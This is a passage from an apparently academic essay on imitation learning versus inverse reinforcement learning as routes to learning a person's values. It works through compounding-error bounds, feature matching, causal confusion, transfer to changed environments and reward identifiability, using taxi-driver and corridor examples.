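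The copying argument also makes DAgger demanding, because it only works if the demonstrator considers her answers carefully. She would have to do so for a great many situations that she would never have got into herself. Her long experience of the hospital run is not much help in the industrial estate, so her answers there may be worse evidence of her values than her choices in the original recordings.

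### When the length of a run stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning need not be bad at long tasks, though these bounds made it look inherently so. They considered the chance that the copy and the demonstrator differ at any point in a run. Until they first differ, both are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whether it is measured over the demonstrator's runs or the copy's. If a whole run can earn at most R, the copy loses at most R times that chance. In the example of the 100 junctions, this limit is 9.5% of R.

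Foster and colleagues then worked out how quickly the loss shrinks as recordings accumulate. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner has n recorded runs and minimises L(π) over a set Π of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

reward lost ≤ 8R · log( 2|Π| / δ ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates. T appears nowhere in this formula. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the copy loses at most 1.4% of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

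For this to hold, Π has to contain the demonstrator's actual policy, and the total R must stay fixed as runs get longer. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = T and the possible loss grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T². The learner should also use one policy throughout, because fitting a separate rule to each step gives it more to learn in a longer run. The task is harder if the demonstrator varies her choices, and in general the loss then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copies did no worse on longer runs. The results of their simplified tests on language generation were more complicated but mostly consistent with the prediction.

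The demonstrators on the robot and the Atari game were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and a neural network can probably represent such a program's policy quite well. It is much less clear that Π could contain a person's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when Π does not contain the demonstrator's policy. In some cases, one policy in Π produces runs very like the demonstrator's, but cloning picks another whose mismatch grows in proportion to the length of the run until it is close to its maximum. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but the known method for extracting it is impractical to compute. For any method that adds up a loss step by step, as cloning does, the mismatch grows with length in the worst case.

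A common cause is that the demonstrator can see or remember things that the learner can't, which must be true of nearly every reflective person. The lawyer's decision to drive a taxi depended on conversations that no camera in the taxi recorded. Copies of people are probably less likely to meet this condition than any other in Foster and colleagues' theorem.

Continuous actions create another difficulty. A copy can match "left" exactly, but it will never match a steering angle to the last decimal place, so it differs from the demonstrator at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic copy can then grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out small disturbances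 by itself. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

Their result also covers inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the recordings and has no further interaction with the environment, so it gives no reason to prefer learning values. It also suggests some remedies. For example, simple cloning works if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual paths. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a reason why the spread matters. A good fit to the demonstrator's runs guarantees only that the copy is accurate close to those runs.

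More complex policies can help too. Many robots now use action chunking, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy that predicted each action from an earlier state reduced the compounding of errors as much as chunking did. This casts doubt on the common explanation that chunking works because making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances to go wrong. Researchers are still working out why some copies stay on course, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of task.

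### Matching totals instead of actions

To show that a copy serves the demonstrator's values, it would be better to compare what the two policies achieve than to count their disagreements. That comparison seems to require knowing her reward function, but Abbeel and Ng found a way to make it without that knowledge.

Suppose that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features and w lists their weights. Add up each feature over a run, discounting later steps as usual, and average over many runs. The result, μ(π), is a list of numbers called the feature expectations of the policy π. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is simply w · μ(π). For the copy and the demonstrator, it follows that

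|V(copy) − V(demonstrator)| = |w · (μ(copy) − μ(demonstrator))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(copy) − μ(demonstrator)‖

where the double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. If the weights have a length of at most 1, and the two lists of averages are within a distance η of each other, then the two values differ by at most η. This holds for *every* such w, including the true one, which nobody knows.

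Suppose the taxi driver's trips average 12 minutes, no tolls and one view of the river, while the copy's average 12.3 minutes, no tolls and 0.9 views. The distance between the two lists of averages is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32. The copy does at most 0.32 worse by her values whether she takes the bridge to save time or to see the river, so the observer doesn't need to know her reason to rely on this limit.

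Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops searching when no reward weights of length at most 1 make the expert outperform every policy found so far by more than η. They proved that it stops after a small number of rounds and that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert by her unknown reward function. The algorithm may never recover that function.

This result is the strongest formal support for the view that copying is enough. The copy only has to bring about the same totals, not choose the same actions, and the observer does not need to know her values. But the result has several conditions, and some are hard to meet when the reward function stands for a person's values.

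The list of features has to include everything she cares about. If she avoids the street by the primary school at three in the afternoon, and no feature records this, a copy can match every average and still drive past the school each day. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features, so that only the averages matter. Suppose passengers have to reach the hospital within 15 minutes. A copy that takes 11 minutes on nine trips and 21 on the tenth has the same average as a driver who always takes 12, but the copy gets one passenger in ten there late. A feature for "took more than 15 minutes" would solve this, but someone would have to think of including it.

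The limit on the weights matters, even though one can always rescale them, because rescaling doesn't make a crash less serious. If a crash has a weight of 1,000, one extra crash per thousand trips lowers the average score by one point per trip, so the averages have to match much more closely. The roads and starting points must also stay the same, because the copy's averages depend on them.

The machine must also be able to match the totals. In his Arbital post on the method, Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. The algorithm may settle on weights that reward collecting stars, since that is what distinguishes the human from the machine. The machine then spends its time trying and failing to collect them and scores very little, although it could have scored as well as the human in other ways. Christiano suggests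 that the human look at what the algorithm has learned and stop collecting stars.

Even when matching succeeds, it may not single out one policy. *Imitation Learning*, a chapter of lecture notes from Stanford, points out that quite different policies can have the same feature expectations, and that a policy chosen from among them may favour some runs for reasons unconnected with the demonstrator. Maximum entropy IRL deals with this by choosing, among the distributions over runs that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, the one closest to uniform. She loses nothing whichever policy the machine picks if the features are complete, but if they are incomplete, the policies may differ in something she cares about.

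### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most of these guarantees apply to runs that start afresh, so a taxi that crashes in one run is undamaged at the start of the next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed for a world that never resets.

The imitator keeps a weighted list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator chooses an action. At each step it considers only the leading models. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers set in advance. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator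 asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose there are two leading models of the taxi driver at some junction. In the first, she turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. In the second, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.7, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks her with probability 0.2. If the first model is correct, the total chance of a right turn is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, compared with 0.10 if she were driving. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the total chance of any action is at most the demonstrator's chance of taking it multiplied by one plus the chance of asking.

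Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests become rarer over time and the true model stays among the leading ones throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. Their main theorem concerns events that would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time. It puts an upper limit on the chance that such an event happens under the imitator while the true model is still a leading one, and this limit falls to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. Nobody has to list the bad events in advance or say how bad they could be. This is attractive because people may have an excellent reason for keeping something extremely unlikely.

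The limit falls very slowly, however. With 100 steps, two actions, α = 0.001 and an initial weight of 0.01 on the true model, the limit is below 1, and so informative, only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−158,000). The theorem is better read as a proof that such imitators can exist than as an assurance about any particular one.

In a toy example, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop looking like hers. The imitator started with about half a million models of her and ran for 32,768 time steps. Over 20 runs, it asked her for a recommendation about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit. Clients needed a restaurant at about three steps in eight, so she made roughly 4% of the recommendations.

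Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are two assumptions, that the list includes the true model, which they call infeasible in many contexts, and that α is well chosen. The main theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The design greatly helps the copying argument because it consults the demonstrator where her past choices leave doubt, and it can wait while she thinks, provided the taxi is not already in the junction. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a related imitator that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and abstains when it might go wrong, even if the dynamics have changed.

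### Good predictions from the wrong cue

A copy can also predict the demonstrator well by relying on something that has no influence on her. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network that never saw the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and because the light comes on only after the car brakes, nothing turns it on once this network is driving.

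Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 frames and includes one stop. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the frame where the driver starts to brake, when the light is still off, and in the frame where she lets go, when it is still on. The usual error rate, averaged over frames, is therefore only 0.2%, but a car that follows the rule will never begin to brake. This failure would show up in Foster and colleagues' measure, because the rule differs from the driver somewhere in every run that includes a stop.

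To test how common the problem is, de Haan and colleagues trained copies on standard control tasks and Atari games, and showed some of them the demonstrator's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. These copies either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as copies without the extra information, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra information improved predictions on held-out recordings but made the copy play worse.

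De Haan and colleagues also report figures from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in a realistic video game. Policies that saw the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than those that did not (perplexity 0.83 compared with 0.99, where lower is better). But they drove about half as far, 145 compared with 269, and had more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is more convincing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a copy can predict her well by repeating her last action.

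A copy trained on considered choices could make the same mistake. If Bob makes his considered shopping lists at the kitchen table and buys cigarettes on impulse at a kiosk, the copy may learn to leave cigarettes off any list made at a table, whether or not Bob has thought about the list.

More recordings of the same kind may not help, since, as de Haan and colleagues note, it is impossible in general to work out causes from observation alone. They instead train one network that can act on any subset of the possible cues, and then find out which subset is right. Researchers can do this by letting the network drive under different subsets to see which earns the most reward, or by asking the demonstrator what she would do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. They report that the second method takes far fewer questions than DAgger. However, the driving test needs a reward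 signal, which copying was supposed to do without, and it may be too dangerous to put a human driver in the situations that a half-trained copy gets into.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes the state in which each run starts and uses the results to mask misleading cues. The method requires neither the demonstrator's answers nor her reward function, but it does require the ability to set the starting state, and the paper applies it only to two simple control tasks.

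## What copying loses when situations change

Even a copy that always does what the demonstrator did can act badly once her circumstances change. Her policy combines her values, her beliefs about the world and her abilities, and recordings of her actions don't separate them. The taxi driver turns left for the bridge because she wants to save time, believes the bridge is open and has a car. A copy reproduces the turn, but a reward function represents only the wish to save time, so a planner can combine it with new beliefs about the bridge or with a bicycle instead of a car.

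### A corridor with a new door

Suppose a person stands at the left end of a corridor, with a wall on her left and a goal four steps to her right. Reaching the goal is worth 10, and each attempted step costs 1, even if she doesn't move. She steps right four times, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. One machine copies her rule, which is to step right. Another plans using her reward function and an accurate map. As long as the corridor stays the same, both machines also get 6, and nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour.

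Then somebody puts a door in the left-hand wall, so that one step to the left also reaches the goal. The planner goes through the door and gets 9, while the copy walks right and gets 6. If a barrier then blocks the way to the right, the planner still gets 9, but the copy keeps pushing against the barrier. After ten attempts, it has lost 10 and is still where it started.

But knowing a person's values doesn't help the planner much in a changed world if it can't find out what has changed. With an old map that doesn't show the door, it walks right and gets 6, just like the copy. If the barrier is there too, its first attempt fails. A planner that can correct its map may then try the left, find the door and finish with 8, but one that can't will keep pushing against the barrier.

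A copy would cope better if its demonstrator had been less sure of the way. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) argues that hiding information from the demonstrator makes her explore, and that a clone of that behaviour generalises better. A demonstrator who doesn't know where the goal is might try the left first, bump into the wall, and then walk right for a return of 5. A copy of her also gets 5 in the original corridor, but it gets 9 once there is a door, with or without the barrier. This is a problem for the view that experienced, reflective people are the best ones to copy, because a demonstrator who knows the corridor well searches it less, so a copy can learn less from her about searching.

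People seem to separate values from beliefs when they learn from one another. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues asked 43 people to watch two agents choose between slot machines that paid out food. The participants had already learned which foods each agent liked, and only one agent shared their tastes. They never saw which food came out, but on a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that they would receive food from one of their choices. Copying the agent with similar tastes works well, but copying the other leads to the food the participant likes least.

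The participants chose their own best machine about equally often in both cases, although they chose their worst one somewhat more often after watching the agent with different tastes. A model in which they used the agent's tastes to work out what each machine gave out fitted their choices better than a model in which they copied, even when the researchers let the copying model reverse its preferences for the dissimilar agent. The participants knew the agents' preferences and inferred facts about the machines, whereas value learning infers the preferences. Both depend on separating what an agent wants from what it believes. An observer who knows one can infer the other from the agent's behaviour, but inferring both at once is much harder.

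### What a copy has no way of working out

Suppose the city opens a tunnel that takes the taxi from the station to the hospital in eight minutes. A reward function of minus one per minute ranks the tunnel above the bridge as soon as someone adds it to the map. The copied policy will also produce an action at the tunnel entrance, but none of the recordings helped determine that action, so it could be almost anything. Ng and Russell claimed this advantage in transfer for reward functions, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still count it in favour of IRL.

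New restrictions cause a similar problem, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats them alongside new dynamics. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded trips the driver took the bridge 998 times and the ring road once, and once turned into the industrial estate by mistake. The city then bans taxis from the bridge. If we delete the forbidden turn from the copy's policy and rescale the remaining probabilities, the copy drives into the industrial estate half the time. The driver's second choice hardly appears in the recordings because she almost never needed it. A planner can take the bridge off its map and pick the best remaining route, if it has found the right reward function among the many that fit her behaviour.

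A copy also keeps habits after the reasons for them have gone. The driver avoids the street by the primary school at three in the afternoon. If the school moves across town, she will start using that street again and avoid the one by the new school, but the copy will do neither. A reward function helps here only if it represents her reason. A penalty for driving close to crowds of children would lead the machine to change its route as she does, whereas a penalty for driving down the original street at three would lead it to make the same mistakes as the copy.

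Recordings don't distinguish means from ends, and people don't always either. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people copied even irrelevant actions, whereas chimpanzees tended to pursue the demonstrator's goal without copying her specific behaviour. If the taxi driver taps her meter twice before every trip because an old one used to stick, a policy trained to copy her will tap a new meter too. The taps are harmless, but an engineer who has to shorten the routine cannot tell from the policy whether they matter more or less than the glance in the mirror that follows them.

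*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a machine learn what to achieve from a user's feedback and how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. One advantage of this separation is that when the machine misbehaves, its designers can ask whether it has the wrong objective or is pursuing the right one badly, whereas with a copied policy they can only ask whether it matches the demonstrator.

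Copying is not much use if the demonstrator was wrong. Suppose the person in the corridor always loses her bearings and steps back once, taking six steps and getting 4. A faithful copy also gets 4. *SPLASH!* (2025) gives the standard argument for IRL, that recovering a demonstrator's true intentions can lead to an optimal policy even if her demonstrations were not optimal. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to walk straight to the goal and get 6. But to learn this, the learner has to identify the backward step as a mistake. If it treats everything she does as deliberate, it may infer that she likes that part of the corridor.

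The copy has no standard for judging the backward step a mistake. Cloning minimises its loss when the copy steps back exactly as often as she does, so any improvement on her behaviour increases the loss. She can watch the copy, object, and record new demonstrations, but the policy gives nobody else a reason to object on her behalf. This should matter less often with a reflective demonstrator, who makes fewer mistakes, but those she does make may be harder to catch because her own checking has already missed them.

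### The ceiling near the demonstrator's skill

Leike and colleagues accept that a machine that imitated aligned human behaviour well enough should also be aligned, but they doubt that imitation can compete with other methods in the longer term. This is partly because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. They say that imitators that outperform humans typically do so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably. They add that much skilled work depends on thoughts that leave little trace in what a person does. For example, someone may solve a problem because it reminds her of one in a different field, and a recording of her solution will not include that comparison.

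The ceiling depends partly on what the person has to supply. To demonstrate a backflip, she has to be able to do one, but to reward a machine for a backflip, she only has to recognise one. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. This seems right for backflips but is less clear for the choices that most need reflection. For example, the lawyer who became a taxi driver may not be able to judge for twenty years whether he chose well.

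In chess, however, copies have played better than every player they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The networks were given the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or a score for each move. Those trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500.

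They did so because of how they chose their moves. A plain copy takes each action with the probability it learned. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards zero, the machine comes to take the most likely action almost always.

Suppose three taxi drivers each know a different one of three districts perfectly, and pick at random among four roads in the other two. Averaged over the districts, each driver picks the best road half the time, since (1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½. A copy trained on all three drivers gives the best road in any district a probability of 1/2 and each of the others a probability of 1/6. At a temperature of τ = 1, it is right half the time, no better than any of the drivers. At τ = 0.5 it is right 75% of the time, and when τ is near zero it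 is almost always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a copy at τ = 1 cannot beat the best of its experts, because its average reward is the average of theirs.

A low temperature works like a majority vote, so it removes errors that the experts don't share. It raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40% on average in games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Most of the gain came from relatively few positions, presumably those where weak players tend to blunder. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 do not differ in this way. They also found that the stronger group's moves varied less, which fits this explanation.

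Averaging probably helps less when a machine copies one reflective person. Zhang and colleagues show that a low temperature can also improve on a single expert if she makes her mistakes at random, but reflection should already have removed many of those. A low temperature makes consistent mistakes more frequent. If Bob buys cigarettes in 90% of ordinary weeks, a copy of him at τ = 0.5 buys them in almost 99%. It also removes useful variety. If the driver takes the ring road on one trip in ten to see whether the roadworks have finished, a copy at a very low temperature will stop checking.

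Averaging doesn't make up for the loss when situations change, either. The theory assumes that a model is used in the same conditions it was trained in, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a copy can outperform its sources. The copy can draw on the right specialist for each question, or combine what several people know in a way that none of them did. Combining knowledge might help in some situations no demonstrator faced, if the training data are varied enough and include examples of such combinations. The paper tests these ideas only in a controlled setting, and its framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

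Christiano proposes on Arbital to raise the limit on what a copy can do by improving the demonstrator. She can use AI systems while she gives her demonstrations, so that the machine learns to act as she would with their help. If the taxi driver used a navigation app, her copy would find routes that she would have missed by herself. Christiano suspects that this approach could make full use of AI systems' abilities, but calls that a big open question. It improves the demonstrations without making them cover more situations, so the copy may still fail at the new tunnel.

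### A learner with different abilities

A demonstrator's policy suits her own abilities, and the machine's may be different. In Christiano's block-stacking example, the person usually succeeds in three seconds and fails 5% of the time, while the robot needs ten seconds to succeed. If the robot always fails, its result matches a separate attempt by the person 5% of the time. If it fails 5% of the time, as she does, and otherwise succeeds slowly, the results match only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. By this measure, the robot that always fails is twenty times better at imitating her. The loss that behavioural cloning minimises doesn't distinguish between the two robots, because both give her usual quick success a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite.

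As Christiano observes on Arbital, this undermines the promise that a copy will never do anything its user wouldn't do. An imperfect copy gives no such guarantee, and the user should not want one, because it would rule out succeeding slowly, which she never does. He thinks the most obvious response is to return to maximising something, which could be an inferred reward function or the score that a person gives the robot's actions for how well they reproduce the intended behaviour. When he wrote the post, he considered this the only response that anyone really understood, but he still wanted to repair imitation because maximisation has its own dangers.

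His fix, which he calls "meeting halfway" on Arbital, changes the demonstrations. In a game between a person, Hugh, and two machines, Arthur and Eva, Arthur has to learn the task and Eva has to guess whether Hugh or Arthur did it.

1. Hugh always completes the task, but he does it in a way that he hopes will make Eva mistake him for Arthur.
2. Arthur learns to produce whatever makes Eva mistake it for Hugh. It has no other information about the task.
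3. Eva learns to tell them apart, and both of the others adjust to its guesses.
4. The rounds continue until one of the players can make no further progress.

In the block-stacking example, Eva soon learns that anyone who finishes in three seconds is Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten. Eva can then tell the two apart only if Arthur knocks the blocks over more often, so Arthur learns to stack them slowly. Hugh is now demonstrating what he would want from a robot with Arthur's abilities. This fits the copying argument quite well, since a thoughtful demonstrator would presumably consider who will act on her example.

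Christiano sees a safety advantage in the game never rewarding Arthur for its effects on the outside world. Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task, and Hugh is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action. If Eva can recognise such an action, it will attribute that action to Arthur, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

However, Arthur can learn a task only if Arthur and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the method can't teach Arthur to move, although both can move. The method may therefore teach Arthur less than either of them can already do. Hugh could get help from other machines. In a video game, for instance, he could steer a character with commands such as "move to point X", so that its path looks less human. He also has to understand how Eva recognises him, which may be difficult if Eva is a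 large neural network.

The game takes a lot of Hugh's time as well. Christiano suggests that Arthur should mostly work alone after training. Now and then the system would pause before carrying out one of Arthur's actions, and Hugh would produce his own without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then try to tell which was whose. This limits Hugh's work, but he still has to be available for as long as the machine is in use.

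### Tests in changed environments

Fairly early experiments with neural networks supported the claim that a reward function transfers better than a policy, but only for a particular kind of reward function. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) used a method that resembles Christiano's game without Hugh's help. A network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the machine's, the machine learns to make the two harder to distinguish, and the researchers extract a reward function from the network.

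A reward function learned in this way can fit the demonstrations and still fail to transfer. In the corridor, a reward of 0 for each step right and −2 for each step left also makes walking right the best policy, but it only restates that policy. A planner that used it would ignore the new door and push against the barrier for ever without penalty.

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues made the network compute

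f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. They use g as the reward function. It depends only on where the machine is, so it cannot reward a turn for its own sake, and h absorbs the part of the signal that reflects the layout of the original environment. They proved that a reward function of this kind that explains the demonstrator's behaviour remains correct when the dynamics change, if her true reward also depends only on the state and the original environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect.

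They then tested the method in simulation. In small random environments with 16 states, it recovered the true reward function, and planning with that reward was optimal even after they changed the transitions. A version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze, they moved a wall so that the machine had to go round it on the right instead of the left. Only the version whose reward depended on state alone reached the goal consistently. The copied policy and the reward functions that depended on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

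In the hardest test, a four-legged robot called an "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. These are the average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| Method | Practised with the damaged body? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward function | Yes | 315.5 |
| Learned reward function, state only | Yes | 130.3 |
| Older adversarial IRL method, state only | Yes | −43.4 |
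| Older adversarial IRL method, states and actions | Yes | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | No | −58.8 |

With the learned reward function, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated. The copied policy did not move it forwards at all. But comparing their scores, 130.3 and −58.8, is not quite fair, because the robot with the learned reward function could practise with its damaged body and the copy could not. The maze is better evidence that the kind of reward function matters, since action-dependent rewards failed there even though the agent could practise again. Even with the successful reward function, the damaged ant scored only about 41% of what it did with the true one.

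Inferring rewards brought little benefit when nothing changed. On the undamaged ant, the copy scored 1358.7 and a version of the new method without the state-only restriction scored 1238.6, compared with 1537.9 for the demonstrator. On another simulated animal, the half-cheetah, the restriction cut the score from 1839.8 to 891.9. A designer may therefore have to give up some performance in familiar conditions to get a reward function that works in new ones. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm during training also strongly affects how well the recovered reward function transfers.

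More recent simulations by Keßler and colleagues suggest that a learner can copy choices and still adapt, if it has a model of the world. Their learners searched for rewards in a grid of 100 squares with walls. Four of the squares were worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points, and learners lost 1 point for each unrewarded move. For ten episodes, each learner could watch an expert that had practised in the same grid for 120 episodes. The learner then had ten episodes alone. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 1,000 simulations. When the expert left, two of the rewards swapped places in one experiment, the starting squares moved in another, and nothing changed in the third.

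Some learners copied the expert's choices by mixing their own policy with a rule that moved them as close as possible to the expert. Others let the expert's behaviour shape their values, meaning the reward they expected from each action. Whenever the expert took an action in some square, these learners added a bonus to their own estimate of that action's value there. Neither kind of learner tried to infer the expert's goals. Each kind had one version that relied on habit and another that also learned a map and planned with it.

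In all three experiments, the choice-copiers without a map did very badly once the expert had gone. Even when nothing else changed, they did worse than similar learners that had never seen an expert. They had learned little about squares away from the expert's path. However, the researchers had tuned the social learners only on the ten episodes with the expert present, which may have encouraged them to rely too much on the expert.

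The choice-copiers with a map did much better. In the unchanged grid, they kept improving after the expert left and finished ahead of both kinds of value-shaped learner. When the starting squares moved, they were the only social learners whose performance did not dip at first. Swapping the rewards hurt them initially, but they recovered, as did all the learners with maps. The swap was a particular problem for the value-shaped learners, because their bonuses now favoured actions that led to the wrong squares. A bonus on the expert's actions has the same weakness as the corridor reward for stepping right.

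Keßler and colleagues did not move the walls or include a learner that used IRL, so their study can't show whether inferring the expert's goals would have worked better. All their learners also kept receiving points in the test phase, so they could find out for themselves that a square had lost its reward. A machine that copies a person's considered choices usually gets no such signal. Even with a perfect new map of the corridor, it might still need someone to tell it that the goal was worth reaching.

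## Whether values can be recovered from behaviour

A reward function helps in a changed world only if the learner has found roughly the right one, and the learner usually has nothing to go on except what the demonstrator did. A standard way to reason from her behaviour to her reward function is Bayes' rule. In Bayesian IRL, the learner gives each candidate reward function a prior probability P(R) and updates it on what she does:

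P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) · P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results until they add up to one. P(behaviour | R), the likelihood, is the probability that she would have acted as she did if R were her reward function. A reward function doesn't predict any action by itself, so the learner needs a planner to calculate this. Researchers often assume a "Boltzmann-rational" one:

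P(a | s) ∝ exp( β · Q(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and chooses well afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always picks the best action.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the taxi driver loses a point for every minute on the road and that she doesn't care how long a trip takes. The bridge is eight minutes quicker than the ring road. With β = 0.1, a driver who minds the time takes the bridge on 69% of trips, and one who doesn't mind takes it on 50%. Ten bridge trips out of ten are then 25 times as likely if she minds, so the observer becomes 96% sure that she does. But if he assumes that she tends to pick the worse option, with β = −0.1, the same ten trips leave him less than 1% sure that she minds. Nobody would assume this about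 a taxi driver, but the ten trips don't rule it out, so the observer's theory of how she chooses must come from somewhere else.

This method can go wrong even if the theory is right, because several reward functions may explain her behaviour equally well. Researchers call this an *identifiability* problem. The theory may also be wrong, which they call *misspecification*.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

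Ng and Russell's reward function of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, but a sensible prior can dismiss it. *Potential shaping* produces alternatives that are harder to dismiss. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Fu and colleagues' network used terms of the same form to absorb the part of the signal that did not belong in the reward. Adding such a term doesn't change behaviour. For example, if γ is 1 and the riverside district has a potential of 5 while everywhere else has 0, the driver gains an extra 5 points whenever she enters the district and loses 5 whenever she leaves. Every route from the station to the hospital has the same total as before, so her behaviour can't reveal whether she likes entering the district and dislikes leaving it.

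There is a further ambiguity if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose the bridge is jammed on 10% of trips, the ring road is always worth −2, and three reward functions value the bridge as follows:

| Reward function | Bridge clear | Bridge jammed | Average with 10% jams | Average with 50% jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | 0 | −10 | −1 | −5 |
| Alternative 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
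| Alternative 2 | −2 | 8 | −1 | 3 |

All three make the bridge worth −1 on average, so they predict the same behaviour. If roadworks then raise the frequency of jams to 50%, the driver switches to the ring road, but a machine with either alternative keeps taking the bridge.

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains when the learner has unlimited data and the correct planner. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, her behaviour leaves open only the two kinds of change just described. Neither affects how policies compare in the environment where the learner watched her, so the learner can rank all policies there correctly.

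If an agent always acts optimally, a learner can still find the best policies, but in all except trivial environments it may rank the others wrongly, because it never sees the mistakes that would show how the agent compares them. Suppose three roads take 12, 20 and 30 minutes. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 0.1 takes them on about 62%, 28% and 10% of trips, so an observer can see that she prefers the middle road to the slowest. If she never erred, she would always take the fastest road, and the observer couldn't tell which of the other two she preferred.

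The results for transfer are much worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, the maximum. If the transitions change even slightly, some pairs of reward functions that fitted the demonstrator perfectly before the change end up at a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, from each other. At least one of each pair must then be about 0.5 or more from the demonstrator's own reward function, and Skalse and Abate call even 0.5 very large. For example, suppose a reward function gives −1,001 for a clear bridge and 8,999 for a jam. With 10% jams, the average is −1, just as in the table. With 11% jams it is 99, and a machine with this reward function would cross the bridge as often as it could to collect the reward for jams.

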